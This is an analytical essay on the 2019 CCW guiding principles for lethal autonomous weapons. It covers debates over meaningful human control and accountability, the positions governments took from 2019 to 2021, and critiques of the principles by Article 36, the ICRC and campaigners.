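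The chain of command also works less well as a source of criminal accountability when machines take over decisions that soldiers used to make. Under the Rome Statute, commanders can be criminally responsible for war crimes by forces under their effective command if they failed to control those forces properly. This doctrine depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, which a munition cannot do. If a munition kills civilians by mistake and no soldier acted criminally, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch it was criminal.

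States also left the chain of human command and control undefined, as Boulanin and colleagues observe. It might include only officers and operators, or also the legal advisers and engineers who shape what the weapon will do. The longer the chain, the greater the risk that a commander is formally accountable for an outcome that engineers determined years earlier. That arrangement would still satisfy principle (d), which requires only accountability.

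### One munition on two missions

In a hypothetical case, an army has a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead. It circles until its sensors recognise a tank, then dives into it.

On the first mission, a scout has just reported tanks in open fields. A commander sends the munition to search one square kilometre for ten minutes. An operator sees its camera feed and can abort the attack.

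On the second mission, enemy jamming makes a link impossible. At dusk the commander sends an identical munition to spend up to twelve hours searching a district of 400 square kilometres that includes several villages. In the ninth hour it destroys a bulldozer that villagers are using to clear a road.

The software is the same, but the second mission covers 400 times the area for 72 times as long. Suppose that, on average, a civilian vehicle resembling a tank enters each square kilometre once every thousand hours. The chance that one turns up during the first mission is about 1 in 6,000. During the second, about five would turn up on average. The munition will not detect all of them, and its software may reject most of those it detects, but an error rate that is negligible on the first mission may be serious on the second.

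| Standard | Ten minutes, 1 km², with abort link | Twelve hours, 400 km², no link |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over the critical functions | Met, if the operator has time to judge the target | Not met |
| Appropriate human judgment, as the United States uses the phrase | Met | Possibly met |
| Principle (b) | Met | Met |
| Principle (c) | Probably met | No clear answer |

All four standards can accommodate the first mission. Meaningful human control is the most demanding, because the operator needs more than a button. UNIDIR (2022) stresses that the interface, the equipment through which operator and weapon communicate, also helps people understand the situation. With a good interface, a weapon can be both autonomous and under human control. IPRAW, an international panel of scientists who study the regulation of these weapons, argues that new techniques often allow better human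 control, because operators receive more frequent updates and can intervene sooner.

The standards give different results for the second mission. It fails under meaningful human control because the munition selects and attacks a target that no person has assessed, in circumstances no person can observe. Some supporters accept limits set in advance as a partial substitute for intervention, but limits this wide constrain very little.

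The launch could pass or fail the American standard. In 2020 the United States proposed two lawful ways to use a weapon like this without a specific target in mind. One is to use it in an area that is itself a military objective, but a district with villages is not one. The other is to intend to hit only military targets and to have a weapon reliable enough to do so. The commander would also have to weigh how many civilians are likely to be in the area during the whole twelve hours and take feasible precautions. In the American paper, these precautions "may include" monitoring the weapon, so the lack of a link would not by itself make the launch fail the standard. Much would depend on the test results. If they showed that the software confuses bulldozers with tanks, it would be hard to call the launch a sound judgment.

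Principle (b) treats the missions the same way. The commander who ordered each launch is responsible for it, and losing the link does not change that. Under (b), the army cannot blame the munition for the strike on the bulldozer, but the principle does not establish whether the commander did anything wrong.

Principle (c) is more helpful because it covers the relevant differences. The villages are part of the operational context, and the lack of a link is a characteristic of the weapon system as a whole. A conscientious commander would infer that the second mission needs more human involvement, or tighter limits to compensate. But if the commander considers these factors and launches anyway, the launch crosses no threshold set by (c). Whether it satisfies (c) depends on whether the mission complies with IHL, and the two schools of lawyers would disagree about that.

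They might even disagree about when the attack began. Many IHL duties apply to an "attack", and Boulanin and colleagues show that, for an autonomous weapon, this could start when someone activates it, when it identifies a possible target or when it selects one. If the attack began at dusk, the commander's assessment had to cover everything that might happen in the district until morning. If it began in the ninth hour, when the munition picked out the bulldozer, the law required judgements when no person was in a position to make them.

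The two missions differ in duration, area and whether they have a link, so it helps to change one of these at a time. Without the link, the ten-minute mission resembles the anti-tank shell that delegations discussed in 2018, and supporters of human control would be divided over it. With a link, the twelve-hour mission would have an operator, but one who has been watching fields on a screen since dusk. In a working paper submitted in August 2019, the ICRC (2019) warned that supervision of this kind "is not a panacea". Operators may trust the machine too readily, lose track of the situation or feel morally removed from what the machine does. Meaningful human control would then depend on how well the operator could still judge a target in the ninth hour, which is hard to write into any rule.

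### What the text settled and left open

The principles settle some modest but useful points. A government that has endorsed them cannot easily argue that autonomous weapons lie outside IHL, that a machine can be responsible for an attack, or that human involvement is irrelevant to whether an attack is lawful. The first two points were hardly in dispute, but the third gives supporters of human control a starting point. The ICRC's *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019) welcomed principle (c) at the November meeting and asked states to go on to decide "where lines should be drawn".

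The list does not define lethal autonomous weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that India was among the states that wanted to treat the capacity to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, and that Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. In August 2019, Russia maintained that autonomy was not a key characteristic of the weapons. The missing definition matters more for (c), which applies to weapons "based on emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous ones, than for (a), (b) and (g), which cover weapons generally. American officials have pointed out that emerging technologies are new by definition, whereas armed forces have used autonomous functions for decades. A state might therefore argue that (c) does not cover an old system, however little control people have over it.

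Principle (c) also leaves open the timing of human involvement. Interaction at "various stages" could mean a great deal of work in a laboratory and one command at launch. According to the UN summary of the 2019 discussions, some delegations thought that a human judgement remained valid only if it was made reasonably close in time to an attack. Boulanin and colleagues found a fairly common view that the more civilians there are and the faster the situation changes, the closer to the attack the assessment must be made. That would be a sensible way to develop the principle.

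Like the chapeau, the principles neither mention human rights law nor exclude it, since (c), (d) and (h) refer only to "applicable" international law or obligations. Whether it applies matters in practice, for example when an army occupies a town and posts an armed machine at a checkpoint. The rules on hostilities generally allow soldiers to attack enemy fighters on sight, but human rights law generally allows lethal force only where it is strictly necessary to protect life, which requires a judgement about the particular person at the checkpoint. According to the summary, delegations in 2019 expressed "a range of views" on whether laws other than IHL were relevant.

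Finally, no principle prohibits any weapon. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw a consensus by 2019 that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, but the principles do not set a limit. Under (e), each state decides for itself whether existing law forbids a new weapon. Human Rights Watch (2021) has since described a possible ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and on weapons that target people. The second category would include some weapons that a human supervises closely. In November 2019, the ICRC had asked states whether it was acceptable to develop autonomous weapons designed to use force against persons. The principles do not distinguish those weapons from a munition that attacks only tanks.

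## How governments interpreted and used the principles, 2019 to 2021

France and Germany used the principles about seven weeks before the High Contracting Parties endorsed them. On 26 September 2019, during the opening of the UN General Assembly in New York, their foreign ministers, Jean-Yves Le Drian and Heiko Maas, presented a declaration on lethal autonomous weapons by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states that the two countries led. Counts of the declaration's supporters vary. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) mentions at least sixteen foreign ministers who co-signed at Maas and Le Drian's invitation, Wareham refers to dozens of countries, and a 2021 Campaign publication gives about forty states.

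### A political declaration without human control

A year earlier, according to PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019), the expert group had two concrete proposals before it: the treaty that Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted, and a political declaration from France and Germany. According to Digital Watch, the declaration would have covered human accountability, transparency and technology review. Both the treaty and the declaration would have referred to human control.

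The Alliance for Multilateralism attached the eleven principles to its 2019 declaration and encouraged states to promote their "worldwide application". The declaration did not ask for human control, only that the production, use and transfer of future weapons be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". State control presumably means that a government, rather than a militia or a company, decides who has the weapon and what happens to it, so an air force could have that kind of control over a drone that picks its own targets for a week.

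The consensus rule cannot explain this omission, because the ministers were signing a declaration among willing governments, which neither Russia nor the United States could veto. They may have wanted as many signatures as possible, or preferred not to circulate a rival list while the group's own list awaited endorsement. France may also have been reluctant, since Acheson had reported in August that it objected to the term. In Germany, part of the difficulty was defining the term. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) had argued in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Berlin research institute, that the government should first define "human control" if it wanted to live up to its claim of outlawing these weapons.

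Article 36 pointed out that France and Germany had reframed the principles as "a political declaration". This declaration lacked the commitment that had made the two governments' earlier proposal interesting to supporters of human control.

The ministers went further than the expert group on one point. They called for the "clarification and development" of a framework while "development" was still in brackets in the group's report, and they wanted states to work on the "further elaboration and expansion" of the principles.

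At the General Assembly that October, France said the principles would guide "the development and use" of autonomous weapons, although states had drawn them up at least partly to guide the group's own discussions. Finland called them an excellent basis for a practical outcome, and Australia wanted the CCW to develop more principles. Brazil regretted that the group's report did not include a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

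### The Chair's request for commentaries

The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted the sessions planned for June and August 2020. To keep the discussion going, Kārkliņš, the new Chair, asked states for papers on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level" (quoted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots 2020). Bruun, in SIPRI's yearbook, counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society. The submissions in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* came from a wide range of states, including Israel, Russia, the United States, Cuba, Guatemala and Mauritius.

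A government could answer this question by describing what its defence ministry already did. The Government of Canada, which is not on the 2020 list, did so in its *Canada Commentary on the Guiding Principles* (2022). It explained that it put principle (a) into practice through its national legal review of all weapons and its adherence to IHL throughout a weapon's life cycle. The words "at the national level" therefore suited governments that wanted no new international rules. But states were free to answer a larger question, and several did.

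### What principles (b) and (c) required

On principle (b), the United States asked the group to spell out how established rules on state and individual responsibility apply to people who use these weapons. On (c), it proposed that weapons should carry out the intent of commanders and operators to comply with IHL, and it listed three kinds of measures. First, engineers should design and test a weapon so that it performs as anticipated. Second, users should understand the weapon, and the authorities should certify that operators have the necessary training. Third, the interface should be easy to read, show the system's status, and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

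These measures would make accidents less likely. However, an army could adopt all of them and still launch a munition that loses contact after a minute, because the proposed measures include a procedure for deactivating functions but no link that would let an operator do so during the attack.

Brazil disputed the American vocabulary in a paper of 19 August 2020, which appears in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the record of a conference Brazil had hosted that February. The paper defined human judgment as the discernment of the people in the chain of command, given their training, doctrine and rules of engagement. It defined human control as the operation of the weapon itself, through modes that run from "off" and "stand-by" to manual, semi-automatic and automatic. Brazil called judgment and intent subjective, called control objective, and wanted the group to build its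 work on control.

Its example was a weapon that cannot switch from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode until a supervisor enters a password. This helps accountability because an investigator could later establish who entered the password and when, whereas the supervisor's intentions would be hard to establish. But the password alone proves only that a particular person decided to let the weapon act, which is close to what principle (b) already covers. It does not show that the supervisor could see the target. Brazil therefore added that people must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate attack procedures. Brazil would allow more latitude for defences against incoming missiles, where people have too little time to decide, and require more control in offensive operations, especially in populated areas.

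Brazil also offered two definitions of an autonomous weapon. The first, taken from SIPRI and the ICRC, is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The second is an "intelligent" system that recognises patterns in combat and learns to make decisions about targets. Brazil called the second definition more comprehensive, but it covers fewer weapons if a state applies it alone. The anti-tank shell that delegations had discussed in 2018, for example, meets the first definition but not the second, because it does not learn. A government that wanted to keep its existing weapons outside a future protocol would have good reason to choose the second.

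Austria, Brazil, Germany and six other states filed a joint paper that set out criteria for human control that others could check. Human Rights Watch quotes Ireland's summary of the paper. One criterion was whether people could supervise the weapon, interrupt it and prevent it from redefining its mission without human validation. Another was whether limits on space and time ensured that decisions made in planning, including legal assessments, still held when the weapon attacked. This second criterion addresses the risk that conditions change after launch without the commander knowing.

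Britain used the term "human control" in its 2018 paper but later moved to terms that fit principle (c) better. By September 2020 British diplomats preferred "human–machine teaming", according to Bruun, and that November Britain published a paper called *The human role in autonomous warfare*.

Russia's position was more complicated than its conduct in 2019 suggested. In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia declared itself "committed to the need to maintain human control" over these weapons, however advanced they became, but left the forms and methods of control to each state. It rejected the concept of *meaningful* human control as generally irrelevant to the law and likely to politicise the debate. It also rejected the concept of the "form and degree of human involvement". This is odd, because Russia had agreed to principle (c), under which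 states are to determine the "quality and extent" of human-machine interaction.

In its paper, Russia held that the official who assigns tasks to the weapon and orders its use is responsible for that use and should know how the weapon works. Developers and producers also bear responsibility at their own stages. Russia accepted that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make a weapon more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL. Austria and the ICRC had recommended much the same limits, but Russia did not want an international rule that imposed them.

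China concentrated on fully autonomous weapons. It told the General Assembly in October 2019 that a treaty on these was necessary to prevent "automated killing by machines", but that states should first agree on definitions and scope. In September 2020 it called for a binding instrument with regulations and suggested the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as a model. The amount of human involvement such a treaty would require would depend on how it defined "fully autonomous".

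Governments could write these papers without anyone else's consent, and some used them to restore words that the group had removed to reach consensus. France's 2021 paper presented its demand for "sufficient human control" as a reading of principle (c), although the principle does not contain the word "control". The United States wrote that principle (h) "recognizes" that the technology can provide benefits, although in 2018 several Latin American states had refused any list that mentioned benefits. Both readings are possible, but the group had not agreed to either.

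### Sufficient law, a foundation, or a poor substitute

The same governments differed about what should come after the principles. The positions below are from their statements and papers of 2019 to 2021.

| State | Next step it wanted | A new treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | More analysis of how existing law applies | Against |
| United States | Agreed conclusions on the law and on good practices | Against |
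| United Kingdom | A framework to guide the weapons' use | Against |
| France | Measures that states carry out nationally | Against starting negotiations |
| China | Agreement on definitions and scope | For, on fully autonomous weapons |
| Brazil | Four lines of work leading to a CCW protocol | For |
| Austria | Immediate negotiations | For |

Russia came closest to treating the principles as a restatement of law that was already sufficient. It said that IHL did not need to be "modernized or adapted" and that even talks on negotiating rules of conduct were premature. Later Russian policy took the same position, and the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* describes that policy as built on the eleven principles. This reading fits principles (a) and (e), which restate existing law, but not the whole list. Principle (i), for example, is advice on how to discuss the technology, not a rule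 of IHL.

The United States also thought existing law adequate, but it wanted the group to elaborate on the principles. It called them a "foundation" for the group's work and a "cohesive framework" in which each reinforced the others, and it drafted conclusions under several of them for the group to adopt. *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US opening statement in September, listed six areas for these conclusions, from the requirements of IHL to good practices in weapons reviews and examples of how the technology could reduce risks to civilians. States that adopted all the conclusions would have fairly detailed guidance but no new obligation to keep an operator in control of an attack.

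France and Germany built on the principles too, but aimed at political commitments. In a 2021 working paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, they outlined a normative framework that cross-referenced individual principles, and an operational framework of national measures such as doctrine and training. Under principles (f) and (g), for example, states would commit to safeguards and risk mitigation. They also revived an idea from 2017 for a committee of technical experts to follow developments in the field.

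Brazil's roadmap, dated 6 August 2020, used the principles as the starting point for a treaty. It laid out four "paths" and assigned principles to each:

- States would share their national policies, rules of engagement and accountability measures.
- A network of legal experts, with UNIDIR as its hub, would establish which law applies and identify gaps in it. It could report to the group in time for the next Review Conference.
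- Governments, companies, scientists and soldiers would meet to work out IHL standards for artificial intelligence, including certification, benchmarks for engineers and codes of conduct.
- Officials from foreign and science ministries would exchange doctrines and verification measures to build confidence and prevent proliferation.

Only principles (c) and (d), on human-machine interaction and accountability, appear in all four. Brazil wanted to turn them into a protocol with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, specific obligations for the critical functions, and bans on certain categories of weapon. It argued that states had regulated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only after the weapons were fully operational, and that waiting for autonomous weapons to mature would repeat that mistake.

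The roadmap was clever diplomacy because the United States could have joined in much of the first path without changing its policy, and the third path would have interested governments with large technology industries. This flexibility was also its weakness, since a state could take part in every exchange of good practice and then decline to negotiate the protocol.

Several governments stressed the principles' limits. Sri Lanka told the September session that they were neither intended nor sufficient to serve as the regulatory framework it sought. Algeria said they were "not an end in themselves" and needed a legal foundation. Pakistan and Venezuela also considered them insufficient. These governments could accept the principles and still oppose treating them as the final result.

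The text best supports the reading that treats the principles as a base for further work. States had affirmed them "without prejudice" to later discussions, and under the 2019 mandate, the group had to use them as a basis for its recommendations. But neither passage favours a manual over a treaty, so the United States and Brazil could each rely on both passages.

### Kārkliņš's common points

Kārkliņš collected the points that recurred in the submissions in a paper known as the commonalities paper. By the time the group met, from 21 to 25 September, Gjorgjinski had replaced him as Chair, and Kārkliņš presented the paper as his predecessor. Bruun lists six areas of agreement:

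- IHL applies to the use of these weapons and regulates it.
- The principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.
- States need to do more work to determine what type and extent of human involvement or control would ensure compliance with the law.
- National measures are necessary.
- Weapons reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of the technology.
- The CCW remains the appropriate framework.

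The third point, on human involvement, is the only one that records agreement about an unanswered question. Its phrase "involvement or control" also kept both terms in use. Bruun adds several views that appeared in the paper or emerged in the session. They held that human control was a means of ensuring compliance with IHL and not an end in itself, that it depended heavily on context, that states could implement it nationally in various ways, and that it was a process across the life cycle rather than a single action.

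Supporters of human control gained something, because states were now discussing "human control" by name as something to implement. They also conceded a good deal, since the four views included the main American and British arguments from 2018. A state could accept all four and still deny that anyone had to be able to stop an attack.

Nineteen states and Human Rights Watch spoke on the paper on 23 September, according to a speakers' list from Reaching Critical Will. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Commonalities* (Docherty, 2020) credited the exercise with more substantive discussions but warned against treating the principles as an end in themselves. The United States had already thanked Kārkliņš for leaving the group "a substantial body of work". States still disagreed about the status of the principles. Finland and France thought they were ready for national use, whereas the Non-Aligned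 Movement said they needed further work.

Chile responded with its own list of commonalities, which included the need for legally binding rules and the application of human rights law. Bruun reports that most states welcomed the attempt to find consensus, though not all agreed with the list. Some disagreement was to be expected because the list included the main point in dispute.

By Human Rights Watch's count, at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke that week used the term "human control", as did the Arab Group. Those states included France but not the United States, Britain or China. At least 16 states referred to "meaningful human control" as a term that they or others embraced. Among them were India, Japan and the Netherlands, which all opposed starting treaty negotiations, so a state's use of the phrase still did not reliably indicate that it supported a treaty.

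Bruun writes that the group agreed that human control should guide a future framework. Adopting a text that said so would have been a large step beyond principle (c), but the group did not adopt one, and Russia had stayed away from the session.

### The deadlock of 2021

Russia objected to meetings that combined delegates in Geneva with others online, and later maintained that the September session had "no official status". The November session did not take place, and the parties postponed their annual meeting. They did not agree in writing on dates and officers for 2021 until April of that year. Bruun suggests that some states, Russia in particular, may have exploited the dispute over formalities to halt the process. Other governments, including Pakistan and South Africa, had also criticised online meetings because of time differences and unequal access to technology.

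Gjorgjinski could therefore issue only a summary of the 2020 work, in April 2021. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* reproduces his possible elements for consensus. Under one of them, states "shall ensure" that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and its use. This is considerably firmer than principle (c) because it names who has the duty and who must exercise the judgement, though "judgement" is the American term. Among the policy options, Gjorgjinski also listed a political declaration with principles "such as human control", possibly based on the 2019 list. France and Germany had put forward this idea in 2018, but the declaration their ministers signed eighteen months before the summary did not include it.

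Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium chaired the formal sessions of 2021, which ran from 3 to 13 August, 24 September to 1 October and 2 to 8 December. The group adopted a report, but according to Digital Watch it could not reach consensus on how to reflect its deliberations, including any conclusions and recommendations. Pecsteen's summary went into an annex. A lack of time in 2021 does not fully explain the lack of consensus, because the group met for about twenty working days, the most that the 2019 mandate allowed.

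The positions states held in September 2021 help explain the failure. Russia opposed a treaty, a moratorium and negotiations on rules of conduct, and wanted the group to discuss only fully autonomous systems. Groups of states, including one made up of Brazil, Chile and Mexico, had submitted elements for a treaty in June. A new conclusion on human involvement had to be more specific than principle (c) to be worth adopting, but Russia resisted greater specificity. The group could have repeated that IHL applies, but it had already said so in 2017. It is less clear which delegation blocked which sentence, and Russia was not the only opponent of binding rules.

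The Sixth Review Conference opened on 13 December, five days after the last session ended. Human Rights Watch had called on it to adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the parties agreed that the expert group should continue in 2022, when it met for ten days, and did not decide what form any outcome would take. They also adopted a Final Declaration. In a working paper for the 2022 talks, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) looked for common ground between that declaration, the eleven principles and the latest proposals, starting with the points about international law that all of these texts included.

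## How campaigners and the Red Cross judged the principles

Two organisations judged the principles very differently when the High Contracting Parties endorsed them in November 2019. Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36, went through the text clause by clause and found much of it empty and some of it harmful. The ICRC welcomed the new principle (c) and asked states to go further. Both wanted limits on autonomous weapons, so they differed mainly in how much good they expected from vague wording that everyone could accept.

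### A claim that no state had made

Principle (a) affirms that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. According to Article 36, no state had denied this in the early informal talks or in the expert group. Many had affirmed it, and Moyes suspects they were relieved to have something incontestable to put in their statements. He calls the denial a "straw man" and thinks rebutting it did some harm. IHL governs armed conflict, whereas human rights law is fundamental when police or border guards use weapons. A principle that applies IHL to "all weapons systems" sounds comprehensive but leaves out those uses.

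Moyes is right that nobody needed persuading of principle (a), since the group had agreed on almost the same sentence in 2017. It is harder to show that the principle does harm. It does not say that only IHL applies, and principles (c) and (d) refer to applicable international law in general. A government can therefore discuss an armed robot at a border crossing without contradicting the list. The list gives it little support for doing so, but that is because the group dropped human rights law from the text in 2018, not because of principle (a).

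The gap remained in May 2025, when Human Rights Watch complained that the expert group's new draft also concentrated on IHL and armed conflict, although police forces would probably use these weapons too. In 2021, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had proposed a duty to maintain meaningful human control over "the use of force", a term Human Rights Watch preferred partly because it occurs in both IHL and human rights law.

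### Accountable but not reasonably responsible

Moyes's most original criticism concerns principles (b) and (d), on responsibility and accountability. He points out that if the institution has authorised a weapon with too much autonomy, a commander may be accountable under the chain of command for an outcome without being reasonably responsible for it.

Suppose a defence ministry approves a coastal gun that is allowed to fire at fast boats for a week at a time without further confirmation. A lieutenant switches it on, as her standing orders require, and on the fourth day it sinks a fishing boat. The chain of command is clear, so investigators will know whom to question. But the ministry made the decision that mattered months earlier, when it approved the week-long period, and nobody asked the lieutenant about the boat before the gun fired.

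Moyes expects armies to get used to such arrangements. As they adopt each new system, they may gradually change what they expect of a commander, until responsibility and accountability are spread so widely that no one really holds either. He saw this tendency in British and Australian papers, which answered questions about autonomy by describing a broad system of procedures.

American diplomats regarded such procedures as part of the solution. The United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement to the September session, argued that doctrine gives commanders standards of responsible use, and that a state can hold them to those standards under its own law. The testing and training it also proposed would help the lieutenant, who would at least know how often the gun mistakes fishing boats for attack craft. None of this would solve Moyes's problem, because the lieutenant followed the doctrine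 and the doctrine was at fault. Solving it would take a limit on what the ministry may authorise, and neither principle (b) nor principle (d) contains one.

Moyes also credits both principles with correcting mistakes on his own side of the debate. He considers (b) a useful reminder to opponents of these weapons who speak as if the rule of proportionality bound the machine. He reads (d) as an answer to those who argue that autonomous weapons necessarily create an accountability gap, since it implies that any gap comes from the way people organise their forces and not from the technology.

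### The placeholder and the disputed benefit

Moyes had a higher opinion of principle (c), because it connects human-machine interaction with compliance and recognises that both the situation and the technology matter. But it gives little guidance on how to ensure human control, so he called it useful only as a "placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) repeated that phrase, while also taking (c) as a sign of strong interest in human control. It suggested that the more substantial work might require operators to understand the surroundings and the weapon, including what it might identify as a target, and to have time to deliberate. The weapon would be predictable and reliable, give the operator relevant information, and let a person intervene. Limits could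 cover the types of target, the area, the duration, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the strike. The Campaign did not think any of these measures would be enough by itself.

Principle (c) omits, for example, any limit on the time between assessment and strike. It calls for a commander to consider the operational context, but an assessment made on Monday for a strike on Thursday would meet that requirement. The Campaign's version would limit the delay.

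Moyes objects to principle (h), in which states wrote that they should consider using the technology "in upholding compliance" with the law. In his view, people comply with the law, and they have to use technology within it. A commander can always comply, if necessary by calling off the attack, so nobody needs a new sensor to obey the law. Moyes would accept the narrower claim that some new weapons may reduce the risk to civilians compared with existing ones.

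The United States replied, in effect, that taking opportunities can be as important as minimising risks. This has some merit, since a commander who is going to attack a lawful target either way will probably harm fewer bystanders with a weapon that recognises the target better. Moyes does not deny this, and (h) calls only for "consideration", so he is mostly criticising what it implies. His version would still have been better, because a government could then test the claim by comparing the old weapon's record with the new one's.

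He thought principle (e), on weapons reviews, added nothing of value to the treaty duty it repeats. He considered the mention of "terrorist groups" in (f) a step backwards, since any party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror and the label is political. Principle (j) seems to reflect a fear that states might ban sensors and computers by accident. He found this implausible and noted that the ban on blinding lasers had not affected civilian technology, but he granted that a worry about losing access to technology with military uses was more reasonable.

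He saw the most room for future work in clause (g), on risk assessment, even though it is not specifically about autonomy. States drafted it loosely and did not tie it to an existing treaty duty, so it could extend to harm that accumulates over many attacks. IHL does not capture such harm because it assesses attacks one at a time.

### The Red Cross's welcome

The ICRC's *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), a statement to the November meeting, was much warmer. The ICRC thanked Gjorgjinski, welcomed the group's conclusions and said that principle (c) complemented the other ten. But most of the statement is about unfinished work. The ICRC wanted states to agree on the elements of human control over the critical functions. It asked whether it was acceptable to use autonomous weapons against objects in places where civilians are at risk, and whether to limit the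 weapons' tasks, operating time and area. It said that existing IHL already constrained autonomy but did not "provide all the answers".

At this point the ICRC left the choice between policies, standards and binding rules to states, without insisting on a treaty. Its view that the principles were incomplete therefore did not depend on wanting a particular legal form.

The ICRC later recommended new rules in the vocabulary of principle (c). It proposed requiring enough human-machine interaction for people to supervise a weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off. Principle (c) sets no such minimum. Its placeholder was still useful, because every party had already accepted the term "human-machine interaction" and the ICRC could concentrate on giving it content. The discussion of the principles also gave the ICRC evidence to use. The ICRC (2022) saw an "increasing convergence of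 views among States" and cited the paper of common points that Kārkliņš had compiled from governments' commentaries.

### Guidance for the talks or a result in themselves

Human Rights Watch and ICRAC objected more to presenting the list as an achievement than to particular clauses. In August 2019, Asaro reminded Gjorgjinski that states wrote the principles to guide their discussions, and asked for "a more substantive outcome". In September 2020, Human Rights Watch, speaking for the Campaign, said that the principles "were never intended to be an end in themselves" and did not fulfil the group's mandate to recommend options. It also thought it was too early to compile existing law and best practices, which was much of what the United States wanted to do next.

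The text supports the view that the list was useful only for guiding the group, since the chapeau and principles (i) and (j) refer to future work. American diplomats disagreed. In their September 2020 statement, they said that the parties had endorsed the list to begin "a broader process" of providing meaningful outcomes. They also called the principles the best means immediately available for developing norms.

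These positions are closer than they sound. A list that diplomats wrote to guide themselves can also help a defence ministry, and the principles don't prevent this. But the American account of why the parties endorsed the list mainly describes the American purpose, since Austria and Brazil joined the consensus while hoping for a treaty. Neither side regarded the list as finished, so they disagreed about whether good practices or negotiations should follow.

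Human Rights Watch wrote in 2021 that the principles restate existing IHL and offer guidance for discussions, without a clear plan for policy measures. It was right about the missing plan but overstated the overlap with existing law, which fewer than half of the principles restate even in part. The description is also awkward for a campaigner, because Russia treated the list in much the same way to argue that no new rules were necessary.

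### The veto and what it secured

In Reaching Critical Will's newsletter, *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, Acheson (2019) mostly blamed procedure, because consensus gives every state "an absolute veto". Acheson considered deference to military powers arguably even worse, because it affects whose objections a Chair tries to accommodate. The handling of Russia's edits in August 2019 supports the charge of deference, at least for that session.

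Acheson also argued that governments already developing such weapons refused to discuss human control because the discussion might lead to a ban, just as some of them had earlier resisted talks on the humanitarian effects of landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The comparison is suggestive, but part of the evidence is weak. Acheson cites a British call for proposals for unmanned systems that could "operate in challenging environments", a description that would also fit a vehicle that finds its own way through rubble but doesn't select targets.

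Wareham also said in August 2019 that the talks had become "more technical and less values-based" since states made them formal in 2016. This may be another effect of consensus, because a formal group has to agree on its report, but military and legal experts would probably have taken a larger part anyway.

Consensus can be defended on the ground that it included some of the states whose conduct a rule on autonomous weapons would most need to change. By Wareham's count, 83 High Contracting Parties attended the November 2019 meeting, among them China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, and all of them let the principles pass. A treaty among willing states might have said far more without binding any of these five. But consensus did not ensure that they took part in the talks. Russia skipped the informal consultations in 2019 and the whole September session in 2020.

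A second argument is that the principles recorded points of agreement that others could use, as even a critic did. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 on behalf of Article 36, Minor quoted the clause that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" as something states had "collectively recognised". She could not have said that about a declaration that Russia and the United States had refused to sign. She found "some useful material" in the list but repeated that it was not an end point.

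Third, the principles did not rule out stronger measures. Gill had told The Verge in 2018 that a ban was one possible option and that the group's results had to support whichever option states chose. According to Gjorgjinski's UN summary, the group recommended in 2019 that the principles be endorsed and that expert work continue. But the Chairs could not promise that states would agree on anything more, and any state could block the next step under the same rule used to adopt the principles.

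Minor predicted that the CCW would never produce legally or politically binding regulation, because Russia was blocking progress and other states with an interest in these weapons would not allow such regulation either. She preferred the General Assembly, which also includes countries outside the CCW.

### Wording, procedure and the wish for a treaty

If the group had written "meaningful human control" into principle (c) in August 2019 and changed nothing else, Asaro would have had no missing term to complain about. Moyes would have worried less about the lieutenant, since she plainly lacked control over what the gun did on the fourth day. He would still have objected to (a) and (h), but a few careful edits could have met those objections too. These criticisms all concern wording, and the text supports most of them.

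Acheson's criticisms would have applied even if this negotiation had produced a good result, because they concern how the group makes decisions. Whether the CCW's veto is a fault depends on how much the assent of military powers is worth, and people can disagree about that even if they agree about every clause of the principles.

The Campaign would still have called the list inadequate, because it regarded even political declarations as insufficient. This judgement depends on wanting a treaty. Wareham argued that binding rules would stigmatise the weapons and influence armed groups and states that never joined. Those reasons deserve an answer, but they would apply equally to any non-binding text, however well drafted, so they are not evidence that this one was badly drafted.

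Adding "meaningful human control" to principle (c) would also have settled less than either side seemed to assume in 2019, because a state could still have interpreted the words narrowly. In September 2026, when the expert group was about to adopt a report that referred to control, Turkey put on record that references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standards beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control, according to an automatic UN transcript. Turkey also wanted any further work to stay within the CCW and proceed by consensus.

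### Judgements from 2025 and 2026

These organisations now mention the 2019 principles only occasionally. For example, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) cites the commentary on the principles that the ICRC submitted in 2020. More often, the organisations discuss the same issues without mentioning the principles.

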